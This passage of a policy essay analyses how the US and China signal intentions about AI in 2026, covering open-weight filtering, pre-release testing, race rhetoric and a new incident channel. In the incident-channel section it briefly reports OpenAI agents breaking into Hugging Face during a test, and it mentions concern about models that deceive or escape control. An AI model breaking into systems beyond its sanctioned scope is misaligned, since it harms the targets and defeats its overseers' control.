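Filtering dangerous material out of the training data suits models released with open weights. Most safeguards teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a user who has the weights can remove the refusals. Removing them doesn't give the model knowledge it never learned. Someone would have to collect the missing material and train the model on it, which takes more skill, though a government could do it easily.

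Without the removal, the hacking score would have risen by 57.5 points over the previous model. It rose by 48, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The rest presumably came with general programming skill, which Moonshot's customers pay for. An American who looks only at the published model sees that its hacking score has more than doubled since the summer.

The sacrifice is also hard to verify. Once Moonshot published the weights in early November, outsiders could test the version that scored 81%, but not the one that scored 90.5%. A suspicious American official can't rule out that the stronger version still exists and is available to the Chinese army. But if she also regards an unfiltered model as a threat, Moonshot has no way to reassure her. Moonshot may also have meant the gesture for Beijing rather than Washington. Chinese officials had been discussing limits on access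 to advanced models since July, and a company that wants to keep publishing weights has good reason to show them that it can do so safely.

Even an official who believed every figure might not find them very reassuring. In Quek's experiment on threats, small sacrifices did little to make the threats credible, and a ten-point drop in a hacking score is a small sacrifice. A month after the launch, Bessent was still talking about dangerous Chinese models.

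### Letting the government test first

The order of June 2, 2026 asks American developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before release. Participation is voluntary, and security agencies lead the testing in coordination with CAISI. A foreign government can read the order, but it can't see the benchmark, the results, or what the agencies learn from having a model before the public does.

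Testing before release could shorten American companies' lead. If the lead is only about three months, a full 30-day delay would take away a third of it. The actual loss is probably smaller, because a company can hand over a model for testing while it prepares the launch. Geopolitechs pointed out in May that if reviews slowed American releases, Washington would want China to adopt similar ones. That would be a fair request if the aim were safety, but it would also protect the American lead, so Chinese strategists couldn't tell the aim from the request alone.

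Beijing can see the testing as a safety check or as a way for the security agencies to get first use of a weapon. Both may be accurate, because the National Security Agency works on both defence and attack. According to the Asia Society analysis, the order moves AI closer to being treated as a strategic weapon. American officials can interpret China's own pre-launch security review in the same two ways.

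Other events have made American testing a less useful signal. Fable 5 had reportedly passed the government's tests, but it still came under the June ban on foreign users. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. A rival has little reason to trust a test if politics may decide who runs it and what happens afterward. Without revealing the benchmark, Washington could publish how many models its agencies examined and how many launches they delayed, so that foreign officials would at least know whether testing ever holds up a release.

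### Talk of winning

A careful listener should learn almost nothing from phrases such as Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins." A president who wanted to dominate China would say it, and so would one who wanted only to please voters and investors. The listener would learn just as little if the president stopped saying it.

Talk of a race can still do harm. Xiao Qian, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the idea of a race leads officials to interpret even precautions as offensive moves, and makes it politically difficult to propose cooperation without seeming to give ground. Xiao doesn't offer a case in which the language itself changed a decision. The best evidence is one remark from the Shanghai conference, that talk of "global dominance" had hurt the case for guardrails. Some in China use similar language, as in Zhou Hongyi's remark about winners and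 losers.

Talk of an AI race helps companies win contracts and politicians justify spending at home, so a leader who dropped it would be giving something up. But a foreign listener would have trouble noticing its absence. The practical reason to use quieter language is that it removes an argument from the hawks on the other side, though it won't convince them of anything.

### Between openness and secrecy

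Publishing a powerful model lets a rival see what it can do, but also gives criminals access to it. Withholding the model delays criminals while leading the rival's security agencies to assume the worst about its capabilities.

Whether a restricted release is justified depends on what the model can do. If it finds software flaws, the danger in the first weeks is a good reason to let defenders use it first, but that reason weakens over time. The developer could therefore say at the start what would end the restriction, such as the repair of a certain share of the known flaws, and report on progress. Foreign officials could then check whether the developer had kept its word, which they can't do when a company says only that it is being careful.

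CSET argues that officials should consider how and through which channel they reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it. For example, a developer can publish a score and keep the method secret, and a government can tell its rival things in private that it would not tell the public. Private disclosure needs a working channel between the two governments, which they began to build in 2026.

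### The talks after Mythos

Washington and Beijing had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after Donald Trump replaced Biden. Anthropic's Mythos model then made AI urgent again. On April 24, 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic announced the model, a Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing.

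| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| May 13–15 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to start government talks on AI |
| September 20 | Bessent proposes an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York |
| September 24 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree to set up a channel for AI incidents |
| November 10 | Bessent says the two sides expect to exchange methods for testing models before release |
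| November 19 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Bessent then reports an agreement on human involvement in military AI decisions |
| Mid-December | Fourth meeting of the year expected, in Miami |

In early reactions, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, while American specialists and others in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* examined what its editors called the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. In September, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Washington was ready to talk about common dangers. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that when Bessent made the proposal four days later, he kept chip export controls out of the talks. Leaving out the subject Beijing cares about most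 made an agreement easier to reach.

The September agreement is the most firmly documented, because both governments announced it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, calls the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The name may cause some confusion, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, while specialists use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than humans.

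*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Nine days later in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's and Trump's positions are closer than they sound, because an alert channel between two countries isn't a global rule.

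Bessent says the United States and China agreed in Shenzhen that neither should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government can verify the other's compliance, because it can't inspect the other's command systems and a single officer pressing a button might count as involvement. The agreement could still help officers in each army who want a person in charge, because they can now quote their own president.

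### Two meanings of "AI safety"

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese and American officials can agree to discuss AI *anquan* with different agendas in mind. Geopolitechs writes that Chinese participants in unofficial talks mostly raise existing problems, such as American chip restrictions, model registration, forbidden content and copyright in training data. The American participants mostly want to discuss catastrophic risks, such as models that deceive people or escape human control.

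The Geneva meeting went badly because the two sides focused on different concerns. The Americans concentrated on misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese on American restrictions. Some Americans complained privately that China had sent diplomats and general policy officials who couldn't discuss frontier risks. But the American team was also led by generalists, from the White House and the State Department.

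The two governments' ideas of AI safety have since moved closer. China's AI safety framework covers loss of control, as well as misuse in hacking and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Washington has narrowed its official concern to national security threats. Bessent wants to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, and the June order is mainly about hacking. Both governments could start with these shared concerns without first agreeing on what safety means.

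Biology may be easier for the two governments to discuss than hacking. The Asia Society analysis argues that neither country wants outsiders to get help with biological or nuclear weapons, while talks about hacking are hampered by each side's accusations about the other's hackers. A ChinaFile contributor suggests that the two governments might agree to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which each could do without showing the other its AI models.

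Shared testing is harder because proper verification may require the training data, weights and code, and some Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations would be used to gather intelligence on Chinese companies. Yet those companies already publish the weights of many of their best models, so a joint test of Kimi K3 would reveal little that CAISI can't learn alone. Anthropic would reveal far more if it gave Chinese testers access to Claude's internals. The two sides could begin by running the same published tests on their own models and comparing procedures, to learn how the other decides that a model is dangerous.

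### What an incident channel can and can't do

Xiao Qian warns that governments may mistake a technical failure for a deliberate act. The danger is real, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Suppose an American lab's agents did the same to a Chinese hospital, and an official in Beijing put the chance that the attack was deliberate at 0.2. If she complained and the Americans denied intent, her estimate would stay at 0.2, because a deliberate attacker would deny it too.

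A warning has a different effect if it arrives before an official in the rival government has noticed anything. Suppose she would otherwise put the probability of an attack at 0.2. Suppose also that an attacking government would send an early warning with probability 0.05, and a government whose lab had an accident would send one with probability 0.9. If a warning comes, her belief that it was an attack falls to (0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.01 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.01. But if the channel exists and no warning comes, her belief rises to (0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.19 ÷ 0.27, or about 0.70.

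| How often the other government would warn her of a real accident | Belief in an attack after an early warning | Belief in an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 50% of the time | 0.02 | 0.32 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a risk in any such system. If the Chinese official thinks Washington hears about nine accidents in ten, when it hears about only half, then half of all accidents will look to her like probable attacks. A channel that officials trust too much could therefore be worse than none. To reduce this risk, American labs would have to report accidents to their own government quickly, and each government would have to tell the other honestly how much it hears. Notices can also fail to reach the people who need them, as Norway's did before its 1995 rocket launch.

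Advance notice of model launches would work similarly. A government could tell its rival that a model with strong hacking skills will come out in two weeks, so that the rival's defenders can prepare. A government planning an attack would lose the advantage of surprise by giving notice, so the notice would be fairly good evidence of peaceful aims. But launch dates are commercial secrets, and a president would have trouble justifying a warning to Beijing before American hospitals had received one. Nobody involved has described the 2026 channel as covering launches, and it is unclear whether a discovery like the one in cryptography would count as an incident.

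Unofficial contact has a longer record. Since October 2019, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security, and each side has published three reports on what its terms mean, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Such meetings can clear up a missed signal, as one did after the Pelosi visit. Xiao Qian also proposes that the two countries run exercises on AI accidents, and CSET suggests including costly signals in such exercises. Officials could then learn, before a crisis, which of their signals the other side overlooks.

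### Who would answer the call

Trade negotiators run the AI talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the first dialogue took place within the regular economic and trade consultations. Bessent leads for the Americans, and Vice Premier He Lifeng runs trade negotiations for China. This arrangement gives the AI dialogue regular meetings and access to both leaders, which the Geneva channel lacked, but it also ties the dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips. The trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new American chip curbs would test the improvement in relations.

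Neither negotiating team has authority over the people who would have to act. The Asia Society analysis notes that Bessent's staff is small and that the Treasury is not traditionally a major player in AI, while China's commerce ministry can't direct the army, the security ministries or the planning agency. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the Chinese network that would be CAISI's natural partner, has been on the American export blacklist since 2025, which would make it awkward to host its scientists. The analysis also finds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers.

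Many Chinese observers doubt that an American promise would last, because they expect Congress or a later president to undo it. Geopolitechs reports a further fear that Washington would use any Chinese concessions as evidence against China. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The remark was friendly, but it limited the promise to their time in office. American critics, for their part, suspect that Beijing will use the talks mainly to complain about export controls.

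Beijing also has a diplomatic reason to go slowly. It presents itself as a voice for poorer countries and wants AI rules to go through the United Nations and bodies that China leads. A private arrangement between the two strongest powers would conflict with that position. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua insists that cooperation would not amount to a "G2", which suggests that some people in China take this objection seriously. An accident channel is modest enough to avoid the objection, and so are shared testing methods if the two governments publish them.

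### How well the evidence supports each judgment

In the table, "measured" means somebody tested or counted the thing itself. "Inferred from history" means officials reacted this way in an earlier case. This includes the 2025 and 2026 cases, where their reaction may have had other causes. "Conjecture" means the judgment is based on argument or on one or two people's remarks.

| Judgment | Basis | Main support or weakness |
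|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can test an open model more fully than one on the developer's servers | Measured | Limits on the American and British tests of Kimi K3 |
| Open weights do not convince a rival that the state behind them is peaceful | Inferred from history | American reactions to K3; distillation and chips were also in dispute |
| A restricted release alarms the country it leaves out | Inferred from history | Chinese reactions to Mythos; a public launch might have alarmed China too |
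| Claims that nobody can check lead a rival to overestimate | Inferred from history | Khrushchev's missiles |
| Announcing a weakness in cryptography reassures more than hiding it | Conjecture | No official Chinese assessment to test it against |
| Publishing dangerous test results replaces guesses without easing suspicion | Conjecture | Chinese readers accepted Mythos's scores and still doubted American motives |
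| Removing training material lowered K3.1 Pro's hacking score by 9.5 points | Measured | Outsiders can test only the filtered version |
| The removal reassured American officials | Conjecture | Bessent's later remarks point the other way |
| Secret government tests make private labs look like part of the state | Conjecture | The Asia Society's judgment; no survey of Chinese officials |
| Talk of winning weakens people abroad who favour restraint | Conjecture | One remark in Shanghai and the arguments of Chinese scholars |
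| Modest notification agreements can work between distrustful rivals | Inferred from history | American and Soviet notices of missile launches |
| Unofficial talks can correct a missed signal | Inferred from history | One example from the Pelosi study |
| An incident channel makes silence look more suspicious | Conjecture | Follows from Bayes' rule, but the numbers are invented |
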